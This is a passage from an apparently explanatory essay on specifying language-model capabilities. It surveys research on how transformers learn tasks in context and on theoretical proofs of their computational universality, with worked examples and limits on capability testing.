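Showing that no short description exists would be a much stronger result, but nobody has done it. In one sense, a model's weights are already a complete description. Once a budget and a maximum prompt length are fixed, there are finitely many prompts to try, so the weights determine whether the model can do any given task. (Proofs that transformers are computationally universal assume unlimited time and memory, so they don't apply here.) GPT-3's 175 billion weights would fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, far less than a list of 4 × 10²⁶ alphabets. But no buyer could read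 a specification in that form, and whether a short, readable one exists is an open question.

An experiment by Lu, Hu and Clune suggests that a fixed list of capabilities would be incomplete. They had GPT-4o invent tasks for itself and attempt them, and its answers were scored automatically. After 5,000 rounds, it had produced 1,330 tasks that it judged to be interestingly different from earlier ones, and about 20% of its new proposals were still passing that test. However, the tasks fell into just 25 clusters, such as puzzles, code generation and legal interpretation, and repeated runs ended with similar collections.

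The 25 clusters summarise what the tasks were about, but a specification has to state which tasks the model gets right. GPT-4o solved a version of Einstein's riddle (a logic puzzle about who lives in which house) with 17 clues, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. A data sheet that credited it with "reasoning" would have been misleading about the arithmetic. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o itself to decide which tasks were new, so the number of clusters may partly reflect the limits of the tasks GPT-4o could generate.

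If a list may contain general rules, the argument depends on the claim that nobody knows where the boundary of the model's abilities lies. It doesn't require that no short description exists, because a perfect one-page summary that no one has found wouldn't help a developer on the day of release. The argument then shows, at most, that nobody can demonstrate that a list of rules is complete when the model is released. For many readers that is nearly as bad, because they can't use a gap in the list to infer what the model can't do.

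Researchers may eventually learn where the boundary of a model's capabilities lies. Bommasani and colleagues left open whether the many adaptations of one foundation model use the same internal mechanisms. If they do, researchers might come to understand a manageable number of mechanisms and how they relate, and could then predict which new tasks the model can do. If each adaptation works in its own way, researchers will have to investigate each one separately, and what they learn about one prompt may be of little use for the next.

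## How does a network with fixed weights pick up a task from its prompt?

Researchers have proposed four main accounts of what happens inside a network during in-context learning. Much of the evidence comes from toy models, which are networks small enough to analyze in detail and trained on artificial data. The accounts differ on how much of a task the weights must contain before the network receives a prompt, and therefore on what a specification could list.

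Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately.

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

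> output at position j = Σᵢ aᵢⱼvᵢ, where the share aᵢⱼ is larger the better the key at i matches the query at j

The matrices are part of the weights and stay the same for every prompt, but the shares depend on the text. A new prompt therefore changes which positions influence which others, which lets a fixed network behave differently from one prompt to the next.

### Copying what came next last time

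Suppose a letter mentions Hargreaves in its first line, and the software splits the name into two tokens, "Har" and "greaves". When "Har" appears again later in the letter, two attention heads are enough to complete the name. A head in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "greaves" records that "Har" came before it. At the new "Har", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches the key of any token whose vector records "Har" as the previous token. This second head therefore attends mostly to "greaves" and raises the probability that "greaves" comes next.

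Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the second head an induction head. They identify such heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens twice and checking which heads help it repeat the sequence. The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so it also works for a name nobody has written before.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means the later token gets roughly 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, where one head cannot build on another, developed neither induction heads nor this jump. When the researchers changed the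 design so that each key could include the previous token, even one-layer models improved. In small models without MLPs, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice, and at the first mention of Mrs Potter the models wrongly predicted "Dursley" again.

Learning a filing code takes more than copying a name, but some induction heads also match text that is similar rather than identical. Olsson and colleagues gave a model with 13 billion weights lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, even though their words were different. But the researchers did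 not disable heads in their largest models, so their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in those models is mainly correlational.

### Working out which known task this is

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that during pretraining, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading in order to continue it well, and that a prompt full of examples poses much the same problem. In their example, the prompt describes Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The model should infer that the text is about nationalities and continue with "Polish".

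They call whatever the examples have in common a concept. A model that has learned its training distribution perfectly will predict as follows:

> p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average over all the concepts met in training, weighted by their probability given the prompt. Suppose that text of this kind gives occupations nine times as often as nationalities, and that each example in the prompt is nine times as likely if the concept is nationality as if it is occupation. The odds on nationality start at 1 to 9. One example makes them even, two raise the probability to 90%, and three raise it to almost 99%. The examples determine which of its existing abilities the model uses, without teaching it anything about nationalities.

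Xie and colleagues proved that such predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided that the right concept was in the training data and is sufficiently distinct from the others. They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples when a prompt used one of the five, but in-context learning failed when the prompt used a new one.

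But a Bayesian account does not have to assume a short list. As *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) notes, Hahn and Goyal treat training tasks as open-ended and compositional. On their account, the model could pick up the archivist's filing code even if it had never seen the whole code, because training had covered its parts, such as capitals, slashes and the first letters of names.

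### Fitting a rule to the examples

A third account has the network run a small learning algorithm on the prompt. Suppose the examples pair x = 1, 2, 3 with y = 2, 4, 6, and the query is x = 4. An ordinary program could fit the rule y = wx by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that reduces the error. Take the error to be half the sum of the squared differences between wx and y. Starting from w = 0, one step at learning rate 1/14 gives:

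> w = (1/14) × (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6) = 28/14 = 2

The prediction for x = 4 is therefore 8. One step is enough here because 14 equals 1² + 2² + 3². At half the rate, w would have reached only 1.

An attention head can get the same answer without ever calculating w. Let the keys be the x values, the values be the y values, and the query be 4:

| Example | Match (key × query) | Value | Match × value |
|---|---|---|---|
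| 1 → 2 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 → 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 → 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 6 | 72 |

The last column adds up to 112, and 112/14 = 8. The two methods agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order: Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × 4)/14 equals (Σ yᵢxᵢ/14) × 4. The head uses linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns matches into shares adding up to 1. Its fixed matrices include the division by 14.

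von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, prove the general result. For a problem with any number of inputs and outputs, there are matrices that make one linear attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. (They average the error over the examples, so the rate above would be 3/14 in their notation.) They then trained such layers on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples, without telling them how to solve the problems. The trained layers matched a gradient step almost perfectly, and their matrices matched the ones in the proof. Networks with several layers went on to do better than plain gradient descent.

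The same matrices work for slopes other than 2. With y = 5, 10, 15 the head predicts 20, even if no training problem had a slope of 5. But it can only fit a straight line through zero, so with the squares 1, 4, 9 it predicts about 10.3 instead of 16. It also needs inputs of roughly the expected size. Given only the first example, 1 → 2, it predicts 0.57 for x = 4, because 1/14 is now much too small a step.

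In parallel work, Akyürek and colleagues built a step of gradient descent from several ordinary transformer layers, including MLPs, and showed that trained transformers perform as well as models fitted by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that equal performance does not show that training arrives at that construction. They suspect that language models use similar mechanisms. But their own results come from simplified networks and simple equations, and they expect these results to explain only a limited part of what language models do.

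### Finding the task inside the network

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found across a range of language models that a single vector inside the network can often hold the information about which task a prompt's examples show. Suppose a prompt pairs France with Paris, Japan with Tokyo and so on, with an arrow in each pair. A researcher runs the model on this prompt and records the vector at the last arrow, in one of the middle layers. She then gives the model only "Peru →" and replaces the vector at the arrow with the recorded one. If the model answers "Lima", the vector has carried over the task of naming capitals.

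*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this procedure to define a task vector. The vector must come from a prompt that does not contain the test question, so that it can't contain the answer. It counts as a task vector if the model, given the vector and the question, does about as well as it would with the examples in its prompt, and better than with the question alone.

Todd and colleagues arrived at something similar, the function vector, by combining the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer. According to *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026), function vectors can also make a model perform a task within ordinary prose. That paper's own method inserts a signal that can vary with the new input, unlike a fixed vector.

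These experiments use real language models, and some of the results count against the larger claim for induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) disabled induction heads and the heads behind function vectors separately, and found that the function-vector heads contribute more to in-context learning. Few heads belonged to both groups, although heads in each group scored fairly high on the measure used to identify the other. The disagreement may arise partly because Olsson and colleagues measured prediction across whole documents rather than performance on particular tasks.

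The two kinds of head may also work together. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced how a language model with only pretraining learns to label sentences from a dozen or so examples. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the vector at its label. Other heads then use this information much as an induction head uses a token, but match on the class. This is among the most detailed accounts of in-context learning in a language model, but it covers only one fairly simple kind of task. How task vectors form in general is still poorly understood, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which conjectures that they are weighted sums of the examples.

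### Recognising a task and learning one

In task recognition, a model uses the prompt to identify a task it already learned in training. Task learning is when it picks up a new input-output rule from the prompt. A model whose pretraining data included the archive's catalogue might recognise the archive's filing code from one example, while a model trained without any examples of the code would have to learn it from the prompt.

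Bayesian inference over a fixed list of tasks only allows a network to recognize tasks on that list. Implicit gradient descent is learning, because the slope comes from the examples. Induction heads support at least a simple form of learning, since they can copy a pairing that first appears in the prompt, but looser matching relies on similarities learned in pretraining, such as the one between June and March. A task vector is compatible with either recognition or learning, since it could point to a task stored in the weights or contain the new rule.

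In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to separate recognising a task from learning a new one in three families of language models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. They reasoned that if the examples lack correct labels, a model can still recognise the task but has no new rule to learn. The models did reasonably well by recognition alone, but this ability did not improve further with model size or more examples. Their ability to learn new pairings of inputs and labels improved with both. An experiment on a small model could therefore underestimate how much a large one learns from its prompt.

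*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. When the researchers combined the two abilities adaptively, two small models outperformed one with more than twice as many weights.

### How varied must the training tasks be?

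Whether a network ends up with a list or a procedure depends partly on how many different tasks it trains on. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured this with toy transformers. Each task was a set of eight hidden numbers that determined how eight inputs combined into one output. The network saw up to 16 noisy examples and had to predict the next output.

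For a network trained on a limited number of tasks, the best strategy on those tasks is to keep the whole list and average its entries, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. This strategy can fail badly on a new task. Suppose, in the one-number version, that the list contains only the slopes 1 and 5. Given 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, slope 1 is off by 1, 2 and 3, and slope 5 is off by 3, 6 and 9. With noise as small as in the experiment, slope 1 gets nearly all the probability, so the prediction for x = 4 is 4 instead of 8. More examples of doubling won't help, because slope 2 isn't on the list.

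Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like this, and were close to ideal on the tasks they had trained on but poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, the networks moved towards ridge regression, a standard method of fitting coefficients that also works for tasks outside the list. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks made a network rely more on its list below this threshold, but brought it closer to ridge regression above it. The move towards ridge regression is surprising because the list would still have scored better in training.

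The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. This is some reason to think a large but achievable variety of tasks could be enough in richer settings too. Raventós and colleagues leave open how far this applies to language, where it isn't clear how to divide a collection of text into tasks or how to count them. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) taught a rule-learning task to transformers and to 530 people, and found that the diversity of the training examples affected both in very similar ways.

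Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside such networks to explain the change. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states. The networks developed two different circuits for predicting the next state:

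- A statistical induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. It works on any chain, including unfamiliar ones.
- A task recognition head averages information about neighbouring pairs of states into a task vector, and the last MLP uses this vector to retrieve the probabilities of a stored chain. It needs a shorter sequence, but the chain has to be one that the network has memorised.

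When the researchers moved the task vector from one sequence into another, the network's predictions followed the chain that the vector came from.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, the network memorised them and never developed the general circuit. This threshold depends on how fast each circuit learns, because whichever starts predicting well first holds back the other. Slowing the general circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised the threshold about tenfold. The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to depend on the network's capacity. Above it, the network can't reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it keeps using the general circuit.

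With between 94 and 7,000 chains, the network learned the general method and then gradually replaced it with memorised chains. A developer who tested such a network midway through training would find that it could handle unfamiliar chains, but the finished network might not. A specification based on that test could therefore list an ability that the finished network had lost.

Gibson and colleagues also found that the circuit behind the task recognition head can handle new chains instead of memorising, if its vector is large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities of a chain and training includes enough different chains. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore doesn't show whether the model recognised its task or learned it.

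### What each mechanism would let a specification say

If a model only recognised tasks, a specification could in principle be a catalogue of them. For a toy network that has memorised 64 Markov chains, it would need little more than 64 tables of probabilities and a note on how long a sequence the network needs to tell the chains apart. That length need not grow much with the catalogue. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a result by Jeon and colleagues that bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in a mixture and τ is the length of the context. Going from a thousand components to a million therefore only doubles the length needed for the same bound.

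Nobody has such a catalogue for a large language model, and task vectors are not an easy way to compile one. A researcher needs a prompt that demonstrates a task to extract its vector, so she would find only the tasks she thought to look for. Users would also need a warning about what the model does with tasks that are not in the catalogue. When prompted to double numbers, the network with slopes 1 and 5 did the nearest task it had learned instead of refusing or answering at random, and a user might not notice.

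A list of tasks is a poor way to specify a learning procedure. The attention head in the worked example can fit any slope, so its specification has to describe the rules it can learn and the conditions it needs. One sentence can specify that the head fits a straight line through zero when given examples with inputs of about the size seen in training. That covers infinitely many tasks, and the reader can infer from it that the head will fail on squares. Like the rules in a calculator's manual, this one comes from an understanding of how the device works. A similar sentence about repeated patterns could specify an induction head, with a warning about cases like Mrs Potter's.

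Claims about what a large model can do have to come mostly from testing, and the choice of test tasks matters a great deal. A network that has memorised 64 regression tasks and one that has learned ridge regression can both do well on those 64. Only tasks from outside the training set can tell them apart, so a specification should state where its test tasks came from and how many examples the model needed. It should also state whether the prompts used examples at all, since different kinds of in-context learning may rely on different mechanisms, which Lampinen and colleagues point out may interfere with one another. The four accounts here barely describe how a model picks up a task when an archivist explains the filing code in a sentence, as most users now would.

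## If transformers are computationally universal, can a prompt make one do anything?

Theorists have published many proofs that transformers are computationally universal, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. If these proofs applied to ordinary chatbots, we might be able to specify a model's capabilities in one line: with the right prompt, it can do whatever a computer can.

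A Turing machine is an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. A table of rules determines each step. One small machine has 15 states, named A to O, and uses only the symbols 0 and 1. In state A, it leaves the symbol it reads unchanged and moves one cell to the right, then enters state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in state A if it was 1.

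Despite its size, this machine is universal. If its tape holds a description of another Turing machine followed by an input, it produces the output that the other machine would have given. The tape determines what the unchanged machine does, much as a prompt determines what a model with fixed weights does. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, no mechanical procedure can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. But Turing proved that no universal machine can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt, so "anything" can at most mean anything computable.

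### What chain of thought adds

A transformer on its own, answering at once, is far from universal. It applies the same number of layers to every prompt, and each layer processes all positions at the same time. This suits parallel hardware but limits how many sequential steps the transformer can take before the first token of its answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, as long as the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Fixed-depth circuits can solve these problems using gates that count their inputs.

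A person can find a ball hidden under one of five cups by following a list of swaps in order. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ circuits can't find the ball for lists of every length. If they are right, any transformer that has to name the cup immediately will fail once the list is long enough. With a chain of thought, a transformer can write down where the ball is after each swap, so at each step it needs only its last note and the next swap.

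Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of thought adds, depending on how its length grows with the number of input tokens, n:

| Length of the chain of thought | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Problems like the five cups, but nothing that needs memory growing faster than n |
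| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in time that is some fixed power of n |

The upper limits hold quite generally, but the positive results need a slightly idealised transformer. Its precision grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens, each head divides its attention equally among only the best matches, and a position cannot attend to itself. Each layer also normalises its input in a non-standard way. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a large model probably couldn't run for a polynomial number of steps in practice.

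The table gives a theoretical reason for including output length in the budget of a capability test. An evaluator who limits a model to a one-word answer is testing a weaker kind of computer than the same model with room for a longer output.

### Turning an existing model into a universal computer

These theorems concern what a transformer could do with some choice of weights. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) started instead from an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion weights. A deterministic model that reads texts of bounded length can only be in finitely many situations, so it cannot be universal alone. Schuurmans gave Flan-U-PaLM a scaffold, a program around a model that supplies things like tools, memory and repeated calls. This one stored values under names, inserted them into the next prompt, and updated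 them from the model's output.

He wrote one prompt for each state of the 15-state machine. For example, when the machine was in state A and the current cell held 0, the model had to output a line that kept the 0, moved one cell right and selected the prompt for state B. The correct output depends only on the state and the symbol, so there were 29 cases to check, and the model got them all right. Since it always gave the same output for the same prompt, this was enough to show that the whole system could run the universal machine for any number of steps.

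The prompts were brittle. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get Flan-U-PaLM to handle "if, then, else" reliably, so he rewrote the rules to use only "if, then".

A sceptic could attribute part of this result to the scaffold. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removes most of the scaffold by using the text itself as memory. At each step the model reads the start of the text and adds its output to the end, and the reading position then moves forward by one symbol. This procedure matches a Lag system, a model of computation from the 1960s. If every rule copies the first symbol, ABC becomes BCA, then CAB, and so on. More complex rules can change symbols on each pass through the text, and these changes can imitate a Turing machine's head moving along its tape.

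Schuurmans and colleagues proved that 2,027 rules are enough to imitate the 15-state machine, and they found one set of instructions that made Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply every rule correctly. Most of the rules replace two symbols with one, but a few produce two. Without those few, the text could never grow, and the system would only have as much memory as its input provided.

The imitation is extremely slow. On a tape of 1,000 cells, moving the head one cell left takes about 2,000 calls to the model, and one cell right takes about a billion. The system also handles text differently from the way a chatbot normally does. It reads from the front and must keep everything it has not yet read, while a chatbot continues from the end and may lose the beginning when the context window is full.

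Universality doesn't require training the network itself. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model apply them all. They then got untrained networks with random weights to apply the rules by training a codebook that translated the rules' 249 symbols into inputs for the network and translated its outputs back. Several kinds of network applied all the rules once they were above a minimum size.

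Random weights contain no information about the rules, so that information must have come from the codebook. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the behaviour someone wants, but doesn't make the model universal. This distinction is sensible, and it makes universality look like a poor measure of ability, because a random network that can't finish a sentence counts as universal in the same sense as Llama 4.

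### One transformer for every program

The theorem closest to ordinary prompting comes from Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*. They proved that one transformer of finite size can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt:

> ∃Γ ∀φ ∃π ∀x : Γ(π, x) = φ(x)

Here Γ is the transformer, φ a computable function, π a prompt and x an input. As in the stricter definition of capability given earlier, π may depend on φ but has to work for every x. It can't be a table of answers, because there may be infinitely many inputs. Unlike the earlier definition, the theorem sets no limit on the length of the prompt or on the budget.

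Qiu and colleagues prove this by building the transformer, in roughly these steps:

1. They define a very simple programming language for a machine with two tapes, A and B. An instruction can move a tape's head left or right, write 0 or 1, jump to another line if the current cell holds 0 or 1, or halt. Any Turing machine can be translated into this language.
2. They write the program into the prompt, using an alphabet of 23 tokens. A program may have any number of lines, so they can't give each line number its own token. A jump therefore uses one plus or minus sign for each line it passes.
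3. They also turn the input into tokens. It takes the form of a log, as if the machine had just written the input onto tape A.
4. The transformer runs the program by continuing the log, one instruction after another. This is its chain of thought.
5. When the program halts, the transformer writes the contents of tape A as its answer.

Take a program that changes the current cell of tape A from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0:

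| Line | Instruction | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | If the cell holds 1, jump to line 3 | A? + + + @ |
| 1 | Write 1 | A1 |
| 2 | Halt | # |
| 3 | Write 0 | A0 |
| 4 | Halt | # |

If the cell holds 0, the transformer writes a slash to record that it made no jump, then A1 and #. If the cell holds 1, it writes an equals sign, the three plus signs and the @, then A0 and #.

The network has no tape, so it has to compute the state of the machine from the log. The position of a head, for example, is the number of moves to the right minus the number of moves to the left. But attention computes averages, not sums, so the result for a given position shrinks as the log grows. A head that is three cells to the right gives an average of 0.3 after 10 tokens and 0.03 after 100. The construction solves this by pairing the average with 1 divided by the number of tokens and scaling the pair to length 1. Both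 (0.3, 0.1) and (0.03, 0.01) then become about (0.95, 0.32), so the network can recognise the same position at different points in the log.

A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps needs a chain of thought of order t log t tokens, or order t if the machine has at most two tapes. The network's internal numbers need order log(n + t) bits of precision, where n is the input length. For a million steps, log₂ t is only about 20, so in theory the overhead is modest, but the constant factors are larger. Qiu and colleagues use 27 lines for each state of a two-tape machine, so the 15-state machine would take 406 lines, and a jump from one end of the program to the other would take about 400 tokens.

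This transformer also has weights that its builders worked out by hand to run these programs. It contains no English and no facts. It can't process the archivist's sentence about surnames and years because its 23 tokens don't include ordinary letters. The theorem shows that a transformer can be a programmable computer, but it isn't evidence that pretraining on text produces one. The experiments with Gemini and Llama 4 do show that trained weights can run a universal machine, at least with a carefully chosen prompt and an unusual way of generating text.

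### Does this apply to a model with a fixed window?

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most universality proofs don't apply to any single model, because they let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input or the length of the computation. A longer problem therefore needs a different transformer, while a company releases one model with one window. Cui and colleagues compare this to electronic circuits. For many problems one can design a suitable circuit for each input length, but this doesn't make any one circuit universal.

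Recent proofs need much less growth. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep the number of weights and their precision fixed. Only the window grows, along with a formula for marking positions in it. The window has to grow with the memory the computation needs, not with its running time. The difference is large for problems such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes round a warehouse, where a solver needs to remember only the current position of the boxes but may have to search for a very long time. Brosamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, need precision that grows only with the logarithm of a logarithm. Constants aside, a computation of a trillion steps would need about 5 bits instead of 40.

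Many of the earlier proofs assumed hard attention, which puts all its weight on the best matches, but real transformers use softmax, which gives every position at least a little weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with a chain of thought are also universal, provided that the network encodes how far apart tokens are.

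A transformer is not computationally universal if nothing about it, including its numerical precision, can grow with the input. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers sums such as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, where each added term changes the answer. In a network with fixed precision, the position encodings eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero. Beyond some length, the network therefore gives the same output for some sums that have different answers.

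Qiao and colleagues also consider transformers with unlimited precision. They show that changing one token in an input of length n alters the final output scores by at most

> C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the network. This approaches zero as n grows, although changing a single digit can change the answer to a sum. They conclude that a trained transformer has probability zero of doing arithmetic correctly at every length, if training yields a continuous spread of possible weights and the network has only a limited number of ways to write out its working.

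This has little bearing on inputs of realistic length. With 60 layers and C = 1, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until the input has about 10¹⁵⁰ tokens. A transformer could correctly answer every sum that anyone will ever type and still fail to be universal in this sense.

Cui and colleagues go on to ask what a fixed transformer can compute when the text outgrows its window. They find that it depends mainly on how the surrounding software handles the excess:

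| What the software does with a long text | Most that the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | What a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
| Reads from the front and adds one token at a time to the end | What a machine with memory proportional to the input can |
| Does the same, but can add two tokens at a time | Anything computable |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Anything computable |

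Summarising is common in coding assistants. In theory, a system that relies on it can't even check whether a text reads the same backwards if the text can be any length. But users may never run into this limit either, because the system's fixed memory is large and includes the whole context window. The table gives a reason for a specification to name the scaffold as well as the model.

### Undecidable in theory, unsearchable in practice

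Universality limits how far prompts can be tested automatically. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, establishes that no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless this is true of all programs or of none.

Suppose an evaluator had software that could always correctly determine whether a prompt makes Qiu and colleagues' transformer reverse every word it receives. For any program P, we can write a prompt that makes the transformer run P and then, if P halts, reverse the word. If P never halts, the transformer outputs nothing. The evaluator's software could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

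The theorem is about whether a particular prompt works. Whether any working prompt exists is a much easier question for this idealised machine, because one exists for every computable task. If the prompt is limited to n tokens, the question becomes whether a short enough program exists, which is again undecidable in general. It may still be possible to prove that a particular prompt works, just as programmers sometimes prove that a particular program is correct, but no method can settle every case.

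A real model has a finite context window, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply. There are finitely many prompts and, if the software always picks the most likely token, finitely many situations the model can be in. An evaluator could run every prompt on every instance and stop a run when a situation recurred, since the model would then repeat itself forever. But this search is infeasible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, prompts of 1,000 tokens. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about 10¹¹⁰ in total.

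Engineers can vouch for a pocket calculator from its design, without an exhaustive search. But Li and Wang's theorem suggests that no such shortcut will work for all prompts. A transformer of the kind they describe can run any program that fits in its window, so predicting its answers is as hard as the hardest problems those programs can solve. Most theorists expect some of those problems to take exponential time.

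This argument, too, is about the worst case. The prompts that make prediction hard are programs for hard computations, and few people send those to a chatbot. It may still be possible to predict how a model will handle a letter to the archive.

### Ten thousand steps without a mistake

Universality requires every step to be correct. Suppose that a model carries out each step of a procedure correctly 99.99% of the time and that its errors are independent. The chance that it gets through 10,000 steps without an error is

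> 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance of completing 100,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of completing 10,000 steps, the model would have to get each step right 99.9999% of the time.

The demonstrations with Flan-U-PaLM, Gemini and Llama 4 avoid this problem because the researchers made the models deterministic, so that a rule that works once will always work, and then checked every rule. Most useful tasks can't be reduced to 1,857 cases that someone can check in advance. For example, a model working through a tax return repeatedly has to process combinations of text that nobody has tested.

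Errors don't have to accumulate, though. If the model attempts each step three times and the majority answer is used, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to about 3 in 100 million, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in 10,000 steps is only about 0.03%. These figures hold only if the attempts fail independently, and a model that misinterprets a rule may make the same mistake all three times.

Dividing the work into separate steps can also help. Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. In one condition, a model worked through the whole expression in a single response. In the other, a scaffold kept the expression in memory, and the model repeatedly chose the next operation and calculated its result. The scaffold did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on correctness. With 30 operations, accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points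 higher in the step-by-step condition, depending on the model. Over all lengths, accuracy for one model, GLM4.5-air, rose from 72.9% to 83.4%.

On short expressions, the scaffold sometimes made no difference or made results worse, because each extra call can introduce an error. Of the 216 expressions that GLM4.5-air still got wrong with the scaffold, 90 involved output that was cut off or in the wrong format. A specification for a real system has to allow for such mistakes, which a universal machine never makes.

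### Who finds the program?

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude from universality that if a prompt exists for every computable behaviour, any failure to get a behaviour out of a model can, in principle, be blamed on the prompt. An evaluator who accepted this could never report that a model lacks a capability, however many tests the model failed.

The conclusion follows only if the prompt may contain the whole solution. For Qiu and colleagues' transformer, the prompt that sorts a list is a sorting program. Somebody who knows how to sort has to write the program correctly and translate it into 23 tokens, after which the transformer only follows instructions. Universality guarantees that if a program exists, some prompt encodes it, but it doesn't provide an efficient method for a problem when nobody knows one.

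To get around this, Li and Wang suggest that a transformer could run Levin's universal search, which tries all possible programs, giving more time to shorter ones, until one produces a solution that passes a check. For problems whose solutions can be checked, this search is slower than the best possible program by at most a constant factor. But that factor roughly doubles with each extra bit in the best program's length. If that program is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, the factor is around 10³⁰⁰.

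Facts raise a similar problem. Suppose the archive has 500 unsigned letters, and the task is to name the author of each. This function is computable, because any finite table is computable. So there is a prompt listing the authors that makes a universal transformer name all 500 correctly. Without that list, a model has to rely on what it learned in training about the writers and their style, and universality doesn't show whether it learned enough.

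Ordinary prompts are useful because they leave most of the work to the model. The archivist writes one sentence, and the model supplies its knowledge of what surnames, capitals and years are. A capability test is informative to the extent that its prompt leaves such work to the model. Universality theorems allow the prompt to specify the entire computation, which is why even a random network can satisfy them.

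### When the model can run code

Many current systems let the model write a program and send it to a code interpreter, which runs it and returns the result. Cui and colleagues point out that such a system is universal regardless of the model, because the interpreter is already universal. This is trivial as a theorem, but it matters more in practice than any of the other theorems.

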